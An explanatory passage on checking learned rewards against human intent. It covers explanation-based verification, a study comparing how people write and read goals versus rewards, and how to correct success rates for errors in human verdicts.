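If the car stops for a pedestrian with dogs, a human subject asked whether this was acceptable will say yes whichever reward the car has learned. An explanation of why the car stopped can distinguish the rewards without a new situation. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example of an explanation that the subject should reject. The explanation attributes 0.25 of the score to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car might not stop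 for a dog on its own.

After a rejection, the agent shows an explanation from another reward that fits the demonstrations, and the person picks the better of the two. The algorithm updates the reward and starts again, until the reward passes every test. For a reward that is a weighted sum, one common type of explanation is simply the list of weights. A person who could state the correct explanation would therefore give away the whole reward in one answer. Choosing between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so removing a share x of them takes

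k = log₂(1 / (1 − x))

choices. Removing 99% takes about seven, if every choice is correct.

With this type of explanation, the method matched the best possible average reward on four of five small simulated tasks. In the dog-walking task, it averaged −2.6, compared with −6.1 for learning from ranked demonstrations alone. Adding more demonstrations didn't help beyond a certain point, because they never showed a dog alone. The average fell to −13.5 with another type of explanation, which shows how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether it raises or lowers it.

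Mahmud and colleagues refer throughout to a human who gives the verdicts, but report no human participants. They averaged the results over 60 random seeds, with 64 or 256 choices between explanations in each run, so a program almost certainly made the choices. In one passage, the 2023 workshop paper calls the correct explanations "human-generated", while the same passage in the fuller version, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), calls them "Oracle-generated". The fuller version's theory also assumes all the feedback is correct.

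The experiments therefore show that correct verdicts on explanations are very informative, but it is still unknown whether people can give them. A program can compare 0.15 with the right value, but a person has to decide whether 0.15 is too low for a dog. The 2024 paper describes explanations as simple for non-experts to assess but does not test this.

### Can people apply a goal that somebody else wrote?

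The closest evidence comes from *Goals vs. Rewards*, in which Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) studied how well people write and read goals and rewards. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The three tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had only six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions.

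Fifteen people watched videos of a robot's behaviour and specified an objective that would produce it. For a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table with the points earned for taking an action while a fact was true. The other 15 saw a correct goal or reward and picked which of three videos matched it. The researchers also ran two variants of the first task.

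| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an objective | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that show when facts stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with points for facts only, suitcase task | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Picking the matching video | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals than with rewards. In the first study, people often listed things that happened along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. They were describing the procedure, which a reward can accommodate more easily than a goal can. People still strongly preferred goals, and writing a reward took them about 80% longer than writing a goal.

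The 93% score is fairly encouraging for tests like the one on Watch&Move, where a person has to judge states by an assigned goal. Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. But the subjects only had to choose between three videos in simple tasks, where one answer was clearly right and guessing would have scored 33%. They didn't have to judge borderline cases, such as whether two objects 2.6 units apart were "close". With only 45 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 18%, and even at 7%, the chance of getting 30 verdicts all right would be just 11%.

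The mistakes in the writing task also suggest how participants might misread an assigned goal. Someone who thinks of a goal as a procedure may accept a state because the robot is on its way, or reject a correct final state because the robot skipped an expected step. An experimenter can reduce this risk by telling participants that only the final state counts and checking their understanding with a few practice examples. Showing people when facts stopped being true apparently greatly changed the goals they wrote, although only five people took part in that variant.

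If a person writes down their goal incorrectly, a simulated oracle built from it will apply the mistake consistently, and every test against that oracle will count the mistake as correct.

### Which tests remain without a written reward

| Test | What it needs | Possible if the goal is only in a person's head? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, EPIC distance | The true reward as a formula | No |
| Relative reward in new layouts | The true reward as a formula | No |
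| Retraining, scored by a program | The true reward, or a scripted check for an assigned goal | No |
| Retraining, judged by a person | Fresh verdicts on the new agents | Yes |
| Predicting a person's answers | Answers kept out of training | Yes |
| Approving explanations | A reward that people can read | Yes |

An assigned goal falls between the two extremes. A script can usually check final states against it, but the goal doesn't supply the weights needed to calculate alignment.

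Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that prediction tests suit studies with real users because the tests need only the person's choices on a separate set of questions. They also warn that the result depends on which questions are used. As with queries about the triangle, the questions have to include layouts for which the plausible rewards predict different choices.

Retraining is a good way to find questions that test the finished reward. An experimenter can freeze the reward, train several new agents on it and ask people, ideally not those who supplied the training answers, to judge the states the agents reach. The new agents will tend to find states that the reward overrates, which a random set of questions could easily miss. This takes more computing time but not many more human judgments.

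The verdicts will still contain errors. If a person has a false acceptance rate of a and a false rejection rate of r, and accepts a share q of all the final states, the true success rate is

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose a person accepts 75 of 100 final states. If they wrongly accept 5% of failures and wrongly reject 10% of successes, the agents actually succeeded about 82% of the time. If failures look so much like successes that the person accepts 40% of the failures, the same 75 acceptances imply a success rate of 70%. When the goal is the person's own, the experimenter can't measure these error rates directly. The best available substitute is to measure them on a similar task with an assigned goal and assume that the person is about as accurate on both.
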